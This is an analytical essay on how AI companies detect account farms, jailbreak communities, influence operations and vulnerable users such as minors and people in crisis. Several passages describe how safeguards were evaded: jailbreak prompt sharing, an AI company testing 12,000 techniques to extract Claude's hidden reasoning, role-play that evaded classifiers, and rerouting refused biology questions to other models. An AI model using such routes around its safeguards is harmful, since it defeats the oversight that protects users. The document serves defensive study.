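An account farm is a collection of accounts that one organisation creates under false identities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes several. One belonged to an app studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 fictional people on these apps and sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, who thought they were talking to humans. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money. Anthropic doesn't disclose what first led it to the studio, but says it often catches such accounts through general checks for account abuse, because most of them came from known proxy networks.

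Other farms served Chinese AI companies that, according to Anthropic, secretly used Claude's answers to train their own models. The published totals give a rough idea of how busy each account was:

| Company | Accounts | Average exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 273 | 1,100 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3,500 | 860 |
| Xiaomi | 1,500 | 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | 6 |

These averages assume that every account was active throughout, which is unlikely if the companies rotated them. Even so, a limit on messages per account might have caught Zhipu's accounts but not Moonshot's. Clustering the prompts would not have helped much with Moonshot either. According to Anthropic, Moonshot was forwarding its own customers' requests, which would have been as varied as those of ordinary users.

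A burst of new accounts can also be hard to see in total sign-ups. Suppose a service gets 100,000 sign-ups a day and a farm adds 5,000 accounts over a month, about as many as in the first of the two pools that Alibaba used. The farm adds about 170 sign-ups a day, but chance alone moves the daily total by about 316. The farm becomes obvious if the operator counts a narrower group, such as sign-ups with both a disposable email address and a virtual payment card, which Alibaba's first pool used. If 200 sign-ups a day normally have both, the farm would raise that number to about 370, while chance would move it by only about 14.

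Shared details, such as a network address, can connect accounts that look unrelated, but many honest users share them too. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 accounts belong to an account farm. Of these 100, 95% share a network address with many other accounts, as do 2% of honest accounts. Flagging every account with a widely shared address would catch 95 farm accounts along with about 2,000 honest ones.

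Requiring a virtual card as well helps less if honest users with shared addresses are more likely than other honest users to have one. Suppose 80% of farm accounts and 1% of honest ones have such a card. If the two signs are unrelated, the operator flags 76 farm accounts and 20 honest ones. But people who use a VPN for privacy may like virtual cards for the same reason. If 20% of the honest users with shared addresses have one, the operator flags about 400 honest accounts, and five out of six flags are wrong.

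A shared network doesn't prove a shared purpose. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In another case, someone used an account to draft a grant application for virus research, and Anthropic found that the account shared proxies with a banned account farm. It belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A safety team that treated the account as one user would have seen a strange mixture of interests.

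Some abusers use an existing customer's access instead of creating their own accounts. In one of Anthropic's cases, a criminal stole a company's API key, the code that gives its software access to Claude, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To Anthropic, the activity looked like a change in that customer's behaviour.

### Growth in one kind of use

A new feature has no baseline, so an operator can't test whether its use has changed. When Anthropic released a version of Claude in October 2024 that could operate a computer, it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used this ability. The Trust and Safety team used the resulting clusters to refine its protections and act against some accounts.

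Anthropic also used Clio to look for unknown risks before the US elections that year. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work that its rules prohibit, such as writing campaign material. The clusters often led to further Clio runs and some manual review.

A new form of abuse grew publicly on Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. On December 29, 2025, the social network X introduced a feature for altering photographs of real people, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users asked Grok to undress women and children in the photographs or put them in sexual poses. Requests peaked at 199,612 on January 2, according to a Peryton Intelligence analysis cited in Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*. X limited the feature to paying users on January 9, a week after the peak, and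 added further technical restrictions on January 14.

The two main estimates of how many sexualised images of women Grok posted are similar. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimates that there were 1.8 million among the more than 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images from 11 days and counted 12,995 as sexualised. It scaled this up to about 3 million of 4.6 million images, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* explains. That total includes images of men and children, and CCDH's figure for women alone was almost 2 million.

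CCDH's estimate for children is less precise. The figure of 23,338 images in Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* corresponds to about 100 images in the sample, so with sampling error alone the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH also cautioned that it had not examined the prompts or original photographs, or determined whether the people in them had consented.

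Peryton's count must measure something narrower than CCDH's. CCDH's estimate averages about 270,000 sexualised images a day, more than Peryton counted on the busiest day.

All these figures count images or requests, not people, so they don't show whether the feature attracted new users or gave existing ones a new way to harm others. Outsiders could make the estimates only because Grok posted the images publicly. On a private chatbot, only the operator could have counted them. X didn't need a subtle statistical test to notice the change, but it was slow to respond. On January 15, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

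### Jailbreak communities

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model break its rules. People share jailbreaks, so a new one can quickly bring many users with the same aim to a service. In *“Do Anything Now”*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted online between December 2022 and December 2023, and grouped them into 131 communities of related texts. Twenty-eight accounts kept improving their prompts over more than 100 days. Sharing moved from forums to websites that collect prompts. One highly effective prompt had stayed online for more than 240 days.

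These figures come from much older models and leave out private groups, which the researchers couldn't read. They also measure how long a prompt stays online, which may be longer than it keeps working, but not how fast other people copy it. A developer can measure copying speed in its own traffic by searching for a posted prompt and counting the accounts that use it each day.

Reading the forums can save time. Suppose 10 of every million conversations use a new jailbreak and the number doubles every day. A daily sample of 100,000 conversations would take almost a week to include 100 that use the jailbreak, the cluster size in Clio's cost estimate. Someone who read the original post could start searching on the first day. But many posted prompts never spread or don't work, and some of the people who try them are only curious.

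A developer may also see people testing a jailbreak before they use it widely. Anthropic describes an AI company that sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to find which would make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. Most failed, and the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. An unusual number of refusals from a few accounts could have given a warning during testing, though a security researcher running an authorised test might produce the same pattern.

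Counting only flagged conversations can hide the growth of a group of abusers. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with Claude's separate ratings of how concerning each conversation was. In a cluster of role-play meant to get around Claude's restrictions, the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations. At that rate, 1,000 more conversations would add only about 310 flags. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, so a group that mainly translated such text could grow without adding many flags.

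### How companies found influence operations

An influence operation tries to change public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Anthropic's 2026 report covers nine, and gives at least a brief account of how it found each:

| Operation, as Anthropic describes it | Claude accounts | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic | 1 | Tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner |
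| Political posts in Kenya | 1 | Tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on its own service |
| About 70 fake news sites run from France | 1 | Existing investigation of operations in the region |
| Fake accounts and dossiers in Malaysia | 1 | Internal detection |
| Campaign directed by the United Arab Emirates | 1 | Internal investigation |
| Propaganda for Iranian state bodies | 3 | Internal investigation |
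| News production for Russian state media | 4 | Internal detection |
| Automated fake news in Bangladesh | 29 | Internal investigation |
| Network linked to an Iranian opposition group | Not disclosed | Internal investigation |

Five of the nine operations each used a single Claude account. Searching for similar prompts across many accounts works for spam and resale, but would probably have missed these operations. Their repetition was within each account. The Kenyan user asked for batches of exactly 50 posts, and the Emirati campaign reused the same file of instructions in hundreds of sessions. Repetition is weak evidence by itself, since the Kenyan user also used the same process to produce advertising for shops.

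The members of the Iranian opposition network shared no account infrastructure, so matching payment or network details would not have connected them. They also showed no visible signs of coordination. Anthropic linked them partly through an identical set of working instructions in every workspace.

Phrases such as "internal detection" don't specify which sign led to the discovery. Anthropic may have good reason to be vague, because a precise description would help the next group avoid detection. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on how the company works, lists detection tools, the enforcement team, outside partners and public sources, but not how many cases came from each.

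Outside evidence can also appear early. The French network registered its websites within ten weeks in mid-2025, and most of its fake commenting accounts on X were created in June and July. Anthropic noticed signs of coordination on September 11, when the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. The articles were public, but only Anthropic could connect them with a Claude account. Anthropic, in turn, can't see what happens to a text after it leaves Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that threat activity is rarely limited to one platform.

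According to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI looks for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions. Working hours are one such pattern. OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes a small network that wrote its prompts in Chinese and was mostly active during business hours in mainland China. Millions of office workers also fit that description, so working hours help to locate a group that is already under suspicion but not to detect a new one.

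### OpenAI's October 2026 cases

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian operation, which *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines". Both groups used VPNs, the Russian one because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. The Iranian accounts also appeared to come from inside Iran.

The Russian operators mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They set up a fake research centre and recruited local staff, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They also used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

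According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors about their work. In one, they described posing as an education authority in Peru and persuading schools to hold events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed that one such event took place.

Neither NPR nor Antoniuk explains what first drew OpenAI's attention to the accounts. Darren Linvill, a researcher of online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators' attempt to save themselves work by using AI had helped get them caught. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes similar paperwork from a group running fake personas, which asked ChatGPT to polish reports that described the group's security precautions. In these cases, reading a single conversation could reveal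 a great deal.

Such reports are useful leads but poor evidence of impact. According to OpenAI, the Russian operators also took credit for events they had not caused.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write pitches to editors. These requests look like those of a freelance writer whose first language isn't English. The articles date from July 2025 to October 2026, so the operation lasted about 15 months, though OpenAI may have noticed it well before it announced the ban.

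OpenAI had banned another group of Russian accounts weeks before. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published on August 25, describes how these accounts promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. A count of banned groups would show an increase, but this could be due to more investigation as easily as more abuse.

### Groups that nobody has caught

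Company reports include only the abusers the companies caught and chose to write about. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found. For cyber misuse, Anthropic also analysed a broader set of 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. This set is better evidence about common methods, but it still leaves out anyone Anthropic's safeguards and investigators missed.

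An operator can estimate how many groups it has missed if it has two separate ways of finding them. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. Suppose internal monitoring finds 80 groups in a year, outside tips identify 20, and 8 groups are on both lists. Monitoring found 8 of the 20 groups in the tips, or 40%, so its 80 groups are probably about 40% of the total:

$$\text{estimated total}=\frac{80\times20}{8}=200$$

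The two lists contain 92 different groups out of an estimated 200, which leaves about 108 undiscovered. The estimate assumes the two methods find groups independently. If both tend to find the same careless groups, the overlap is too large and the true total is higher than 200. The estimate also excludes groups that neither method could ever find.

### How abusers adapt

Abusers also change their behaviour once an AI company acts against them. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request about risky virus research, and the investigation led to a platform that gave dozens of scientists hidden access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days. The operator later changed its software so that biology questions Claude would refuse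 went to other companies' models.

Safeguards can also push abusers towards another model. Zhipu tried to use Claude Fable for work on hacking skills, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model that it considered less protected. An operator that monitored only Fable would have concluded that the safeguards had stopped the abuse. Anthropic now tries to trace a pool of accounts to one organisation before it acts, so that it can ban them together.

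Abusers who adapt to monitoring spend money and time on new identities, cards and proxies, and they lose some of the benefit of automation if they vary their prompts enough to avoid forming a cluster. Monitoring is still worth doing, but its counts become less comparable over time because the remaining abusers are increasingly those who know how to avoid it.

### People who look like abusers

Stricter monitoring would catch more groups but also affect more innocent people. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because these contain so much personal information. The classifiers also wrongly flagged security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of creatures in the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons.

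These mistakes matter more when the operator looks for groups. If a popular podcast sends 2,000 new Dungeons & Dragons players to Claude, they arrive together, ask similar questions and trigger the same classifier, as a new community of abusers might. An operator who read a sample of the conversations would recognize the players within minutes, but an automatic ban could remove all 2,000 of them.

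Scientists' intentions are harder to judge. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have served both medicine and weapons. In such cases, even a specialist who reads every message may be unable to tell what the user intends. Anthropic concludes that it should offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

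## Noticing new vulnerable users

Operators can find a group of abusers through their shared prompts, payment cards and networks, but this won't work for vulnerable users, who rarely coordinate. A vulnerable user may also have reasons not to tell the operator that they are thirteen, or that they no longer trust their own thoughts. The operator has to infer this from what the user writes and when, or hear about it from someone else.

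### Predicting a user's age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT on January 20, 2026, more than three years after the chatbot's release. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page, also lists the general topics the user discusses. When OpenAI is not confident about someone's age, it applies its protections for teenagers by default.

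These signals describe an account rather than a person. If a 13-year-old uses her mother's account after school, the model's input is a mixture of both people's activity. A new account has almost no history for the model to use.

If the model mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult keeps their account but is moved to ChatGPT for Teens, which limits violent and sexual content, among other things. OpenAI then invites the user to prove their age through an outside company, Persona, with a live selfie, a government ID or both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. After that, OpenAI stops predicting the user's age. People who don't want OpenAI to predict their age can also opt out through this check, if available, or object by email. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults' annoyance at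 having to hand over more personal details to correct the model's mistake.

OpenAI has apparently published no error rates for the system. The only available figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, that the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. According to the report, about 100 million users a week are under 18, so roughly 12 million of them would have passed as adults.

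The error rate for adults matters just as much for counting. If ChatGPT has 800 million adult users a week and the system mistakes 2% of them for minors, it puts 16 million adults in teen mode along with 88 million minors. The total of 104 million would look almost right, although 15% of the accounts would belong to adults. If OpenAI then made the system more cautious and the error rate for adults rose to 5%, the number of apparent teenagers would grow by 24 million even if no new teenagers had joined.

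For *ChatGPT for Teens* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026), outside testers opened several ChatGPT accounts with a declared age of 19 and wrote as young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats about locker combinations, puberty and middle-school homework. ChatGPT moved none of the accounts into teen mode, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it in its replies.

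This result would be unlikely if each such account had only a 12% chance of escaping detection, because three independent accounts would then all escape less than 0.2% of the time. The test doesn't measure an error rate, however. The accounts may have been too new to classify, or the 12% may describe a broader group that is easier to classify than teenagers who lie about their age. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, by Torney and Radesky, lists detection of teenagers with false ages, and of those who are logged out, among the things OpenAI has not disclosed.

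With little effort, an operator could also count conversations on adult accounts in which the user mentions being under 18. Some of these mentions would come from jokes, fiction or essays pasted in by teachers, and most teenagers never state their age, so the count would be a poor estimate of how many minors use these accounts. But if it doubled in two months, the operator should have someone read a sample of the conversations.

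### What surveys of children add

Surveys can measure children's use of AI without relying on what they told the chatbot's operator. In spring 2026, the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI, 2026) surveyed about 2,000 parents and 2,000 children aged 10 to 17, half in the United States and half in Australia. When asked whether the child had used generative AI in the past week, 27% of parents said yes, compared with 38% of children.

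The gap is far too large to be due to chance. If the children's answers are right, parents' answers miss almost 30% of the children who use AI. An operator that waits for parents to complain, or to link their account to their child's, will therefore be unaware of many of the minors on its service. CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* reports a similar gap in a Pew Research Center survey, in which 64% of US teenagers said they used chatbots and 51% of parents said their teenager did.

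Children don't always tell adults when something goes wrong. In a survey described in ConnectSafely's *How Kids and Teen Actually Use AI*, 17% of the children who used chatbots had been shown inappropriate content, and more than half of them hadn't told an adult.

Estimates of children's AI use depend heavily on the question asked. Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group, surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 and reported that 86% use AI. The group's Youth AI Safety Institute reports a lower figure for chatbots alone from the same survey.

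| Survey | Children | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOSI | US and Australia, 10 to 17 | Generative AI in the past week | 38% |
| FOSI | US, 10 to 17 | AI use | 72% |
| Pew, via CBS News | US teenagers | Use of AI chatbots | 64% |
| Common Sense Media | 9 to 17 | AI use | 86% |
| Common Sense Media | 9 to 17 | Ever used an AI chatbot | 67% |

An operator that compared one row with another could wrongly infer a surge or a collapse. Repeated waves of the same survey are more useful. In FOSI's survey, AI use among US children rose 13 percentage points in a year, to 74% in autumn 2025, and was 72% the following spring. Each wave included about 1,000 children, so the two-point fall could easily be due to chance.

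The rise from 61% to 74%, an increase of about a fifth, doesn't show that minors became a larger share of any chatbot's users, because adults were also adopting AI during the same year. But an operator can compare the rise with its own records. If the number of declared minors on its service stayed flat over that year, children may have been using other chatbots, or more of them may have been registering as adults.

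Restrictions give minors a reason to lie about their age. According to FOSI's *Australia Social Media Ban* (2026), half of the Australian children surveyed kept at least some of their accounts after the country banned social media for under-16s. A teen mode that blocks content and alerts parents could have a similar effect, so the number of declared minors might fall while the number of actual minors rises.

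Chakarian (2026) writes in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT only in the autumn of 2026.

### People in crisis and people who depend on a chatbot

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI estimated what percentage of ChatGPT's users show signs of each of three kinds of trouble. The last column below converts those percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's chief executive had recently given that total, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*.

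| Signs | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the total could be anywhere from 1.2 million to about 3 million people.

To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, asked outside clinicians to review the definitions, and looked for matching signs in ChatGPT's traffic. For emotional attachment, the signs include a user who seems to be giving up friendships or neglecting obligations for the chatbot. OpenAI doesn't say how many conversations it examined or how often its labels were wrong. It reports that clinicians who rated the model's answers agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time, but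 judging from a few paragraphs of text whether a stranger is manic may be harder than rating an answer.

OpenAI's standard safety tests for new models already covered suicide and self-harm. It added tests for emotional reliance and for other mental-health emergencies only with the October 2025 announcement, six months after the update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

The table also suggests that most of these users' messages look ordinary. If users with signs of emotional attachment send an average number of messages, only about one in five of their messages shows those signs.

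### Why one estimate can't show a change

A single estimate cannot show whether a share is rising or falling. OpenAI would have reported 0.15% in October 2025 whether the share had tripled over the previous year or fallen by half. Its February 2026 update on mental health contained no new prevalence figures, and the company has apparently published no comparable series since.

OpenAI warned that its definitions and methods would keep changing and that later measurements might not be directly comparable, so even a second estimate might not reveal a change in users. OpenAI could solve this by applying the new definitions to a stored sample of old conversations, if it still had one.

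The number of vulnerable users can grow while their share of all users stays the same. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. If the share with signs of suicidal planning stayed at 0.15%, their number would have risen from 1.2 million to 1.5 million a week in less than a year. A chart of prevalence would show no change, even though helplines and hospitals would notice the extra 300,000 people.

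Prevalence also mixes new cases with continuing ones. When both are steady, epidemiologists use the approximation

$$\text{weekly prevalence}\approx\text{share of users with new signs each week}\times\text{average duration in weeks}$$

Suppose 0.0375% of users begin to show signs of emotional attachment each week, and the signs last four weeks on average. Prevalence is then 0.15%. If the signs start to last eight weeks, perhaps because a new version of the model is more pleasant to talk to, prevalence doubles to 0.3% even though the number of new cases each week hasn't changed. To tell whether a rise in prevalence comes from more new cases or longer-lasting ones, the operator has to count people who show the signs for the first time, which requires keeping a record of its users' mental health.

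With groups this rare, a small rise in the rate of false flags can also look like a real increase, as in the example of students' essays on Sylvia Plath. Chance can have the same effect, even with perfect labels. In a sample of 10,000 users, the operator would expect seven with signs of psychosis. If it drew two such samples from the same traffic, one count would be at least double the other about a quarter of the time.

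A company can also improve its answers while the number of bad ones grows. OpenAI estimated that its updates had cut the rate of undesirable answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. If those conversations increased fivefold, as in the running example, the number of bad answers would still rise by 75%.

### Older people new to chatbots

Far less is known about older people. Signals shows that the share of ChatGPT requests from users aged 65 and over tripled from 0.9% in July 2024 to 2.7% in September 2026. OpenAI doesn't break down its estimates of crisis and reliance by age, and its age prediction only separates minors from adults. Its posts about protecting vulnerable users don't treat older people as a separate group, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has missed a problem among them or found none.

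Some risks are easy to imagine. A person who doesn't know that chatbots can invent facts may follow a wrong answer about heart medication. Someone a fraudster is pressing for money may ask how to buy gift cards, or whether a letter from the bank is real. A recently widowed man may come to rely on the chatbot for company.

The available signals that a user is new and vulnerable are weak. Age alone is poor evidence of inexperience, since many people never state their age and a retired engineer may know more about AI than a younger user does. A new account combined with questions about how to copy text or open an attachment is better evidence, though a daughter may be asking on her father's behalf.

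Suppose 1% of conversations with users over 65 involve a fraud in progress, and the oldest users' share of traffic triples, as it did on ChatGPT. These conversations would rise from 9 to 27 in every 100,000 even if nobody's behaviour changed. In a monthly sample of a million conversations, the number would go from 90 to 270, which is enough to see the growth clearly. But the operator would see it only with a label for fraud victims, and most safety labels describe what users might do to others or themselves.

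Rarer problems would be hard to track among older users, even with a label. If older people wrote about suicide as often as everyone else, a sample of a million messages would include only about 14 such messages from them, and that number would typically vary by about 4 in either direction by chance. An operator would do better to sample older users separately and at a higher rate.

### Warnings from outside the company

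Outsiders often notice harm first because they see what happens after the conversation ends. A parent may find a transcript, a psychiatrist may treat a patient's delusion, or a bank may question a transfer. But their warnings take time to arrive, and they don't know how many similar conversations ended well.

OpenAI has made quick changes after lawsuits. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Ahead of Adult Content* describes the company's safety measures as a response to mounting pressure, including wrongful-death suits, one of them over a teenage boy's suicide. OpenAI announced parental controls in August 2025 and launched them a month later. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that on September 2 the company set out plans for the next 120 days and said it was beginning to send conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning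 models. It formed a council of eight outside experts in October and introduced age prediction in January.

Those five months count only from the announcement of the first measure. A wrongful-death suit begins after somebody has died, so the conversations it concerns may be many months older. The number of suits also does not track the number of people harmed. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, notes seven suits over psychological harm in 2025. By February 2026, a court had combined several cases in California, and lawyers said they would file more. Such a rise could reflect more harm, or lawyers learning that they could bring such cases.

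Outside experts can warn a company before it releases a feature. In January 2026, OpenAI's advisory council unanimously opposed a planned erotic chat mode, partly because minors would find ways to use it. The company told the council it would go ahead, then postponed the launch indefinitely in early March. It said other products were the main reason and that internal concerns and technical problems also contributed, so it is unclear how much the council influenced the decision.

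Independent testers can be fairly quick when they know what to look for. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which had tested the chatbot beforehand, had its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) online by October 7, seven weeks later. The institute had shown OpenAI a draft, which described missing alerts to parents, among other failures. OpenAI replied that alerts work only after parents' and teenagers' accounts have been linked for about three hours, and added this to a help page. The institute stood by its conclusions because some of its accounts had been linked for longer. This kind of testing is fast because testers pretend to be vulnerable users instead of waiting for real ones, but it can't reveal a group that nobody has thought of imitating.

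Surveys are slower. FOSI finished its fieldwork on April 6, 2026 and published the results three months later, on July 9. Surveys can count people who never complain, but they can't show what happened in a particular conversation.

A clinician may be the first to see a new pattern of harm, but to report it they have to ask about chatbots, recognise a connection, get the patient's consent and publish. A case report can describe in detail how a delusion developed over weeks of conversation. But clinicians write up unusual patients, so a rise in reports may only mean that more clinicians have started asking about chatbots.

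A helpline could collect more regular data by recording how many callers mention a chatbot. A rise from 20 to 40 mentions per 2,000 calls would be larger than chance usually produces. But mentions also rise when more people use chatbots, so the increase would need to be compared with the growth in chatbot use. The data would also cover only people who decide to call.

Journalists can find people who would not appear in any official record. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* reports on ChatGPT users who described their own delusions. Such interviews favour people who have recovered enough to talk and whose stories are striking. A safety team can use them to decide what to search for, but not to estimate how often the problem occurs.

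Regulators usually get involved later but can demand records that nobody else can. In June 2026, several US states subpoenaed OpenAI about its users' safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

Sometimes only the company could have known that a user was vulnerable. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst. In the autumn of 2024 her parents noticed that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and put it down to her job search. She confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her parents, therapist or best friend, so no outside channel could have reported them before her death.

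A team that has the conversations may still not read them in time. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. If a team can review 1,000 conversations a day and the number flagged rises from 900 to 1,400 a day, the backlog grows by 400 every day. A growing backlog can be an early sign of a change in users, if somebody tracks it.

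### Whether labelling people as vulnerable harms them

Critics object that profiling vulnerable people can itself hurt them. A wrong label burdens people even when the operator means well. Adults mislabelled as teenagers, for example, must send a selfie to leave teen mode. A correct label can be worse, because it creates a list of people who are young, suicidal or easy to deceive, which a thief or an advertiser would want. The Youth AI Safety Institute created teenage accounts and found personalised advertising switched on by default. OpenAI states on its help pages that it shows teenagers no advertisements, but the institute found no binding commitment to this in the company's legal documents.

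An alert can put someone in danger. One of the institute's test personas was a suicidal 14-year-old with an abusive father. If an operator alerted the parents of 1,000 teenagers, and 2% of those teenagers had a parent who would react violently, the alerts would endanger 20 teenagers. The operator would probably never learn about them, and it wouldn't learn how many lives the other alerts had saved either.

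Doing nothing also harms people, and Rottenberg's case shows that some people have told nobody else. The objection is much stronger against some uses of a label than against others. An operator can count at-risk conversations for a monthly total, or add a crisis line to a reply, without leaving a lasting mark on anyone's account. Adding the crisis line also does little harm if the user turns out to be writing an essay. Telling a parent is harder to undo. At the starting rate in the running example, 85 of every 100 flags are wrong, so an operator that alerted parents for every flag would alarm 85 families for every 15 that needed to know. The operator should demand much stronger evidence before alerting a parent than before adding a crisis line, and accept that it will miss more people as a result.

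Letting users choose who is notified avoids some of these problems. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted person to be notified if the user seemed to need support. If the feature were open to minors, a teenager with a violent father could name an aunt. But people have to set it up before a crisis, and it can't help those with nobody to name, who may need it most.

Monitoring can also change what people are willing to write. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is rolling out age-appropriate features for teens* raises the question of whether teenagers will feel safe talking to a chatbot that might alert an adult. If half of those at risk stopped mentioning suicide once alerts began, the count of at-risk conversations would fall from 1,000 to 500 in every 100,000, and the operator could easily mistake this for a drop in risk. Anonymous surveys asking teenagers what they no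 longer tell the chatbot would be one of the few ways to detect the change.

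## Whether safeguards tuned on earlier users fail on later ones

An operator that has noticed a new group of users still has to find out whether its safeguards work for them. A classifier trained to detect crises in adults' messages may miss one in a fourteen-year-old's. An ordinary dashboard won't show these misses, because a safeguard produces an alert only when it detects a case.

### How a safeguard can fail silently

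Suppose a classifier catches 90% of at-risk conversations among an operator's earlier users. At-risk conversations then rise from 200 to 1,000 in every 100,000, and all 800 additional ones come from new users, who hint at suicide instead of naming it. The classifier catches only half of those 800 conversations.

| Per 100,000 conversations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk conversations | 200 | 1,000 |
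| Caught | 180 | 580 |
| Missed | 20 | 420 |
| False flags, at 99% specificity | 998 | 990 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 15% | 37% |
| Share of at-risk conversations caught | 90% | 58% |

The classifier appears to be doing more good than before by every figure that a safety team normally sees. It catches more than three times as many real cases, and reviewers of flagged conversations find that far more of the flags are correct. But it also misses 420 cases, up from 20. It would have missed 100 if it had worked equally well for everyone.

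Correcting the count for classifier error would still put the new prevalence at 0.64% instead of the actual 1%, because the correction uses the old sensitivity of 90%.

To find the missed cases, somebody has to read conversations the classifier did not flag. After the change, 420 of these 98,430 conversations are at-risk, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about four. Even four would be a strong warning, because before the change a sample of that size would usually have contained none.

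### Why the right threshold depends on prevalence

A safeguard that works equally well for old and new users may still need a new threshold. Suppose a certain classifier score is 50 times as common among at-risk conversations as among others. A conversation with that score then has 50 times the usual odds of being at-risk, where odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

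$$\text{odds of risk}=50\times\frac{\text{prevalence}}{1-\text{prevalence}}$$

The odds of risk are 0.1 (a 9% chance) at a prevalence of 0.2%, and about 0.5 (a 34% chance) at a prevalence of 1%.

Suppose the operator shows a crisis line whenever a conversation has at least a 25% chance of being at-risk. At the old prevalence, that requires a score that multiplies the odds by about 166, but at the new one it requires a multiplier of only 33. An operator that keeps the old score threshold won't show the line in conversations with a one-in-three chance of being at-risk, even though the classifier's accuracy hasn't changed.

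The operator can easily fix this without retraining the classifier, but only if it knows the new prevalence. With the mistaken estimate of 0.64%, it would set the threshold at a multiplier of 52, so a conversation with a multiplier of 50 would still get no crisis line.

Hospitals have the same difficulty with rare conditions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examined 31,951 hospital stays, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. The model flagged 62% of the stays with sepsis and 12.4% of those without it, but only 14.5% of its alerts were correct. In a hospital where 10% of patients had sepsis, the same error rates would make about 36% of the alerts correct, so staff in the two hospitals could reasonably choose different alert thresholds.

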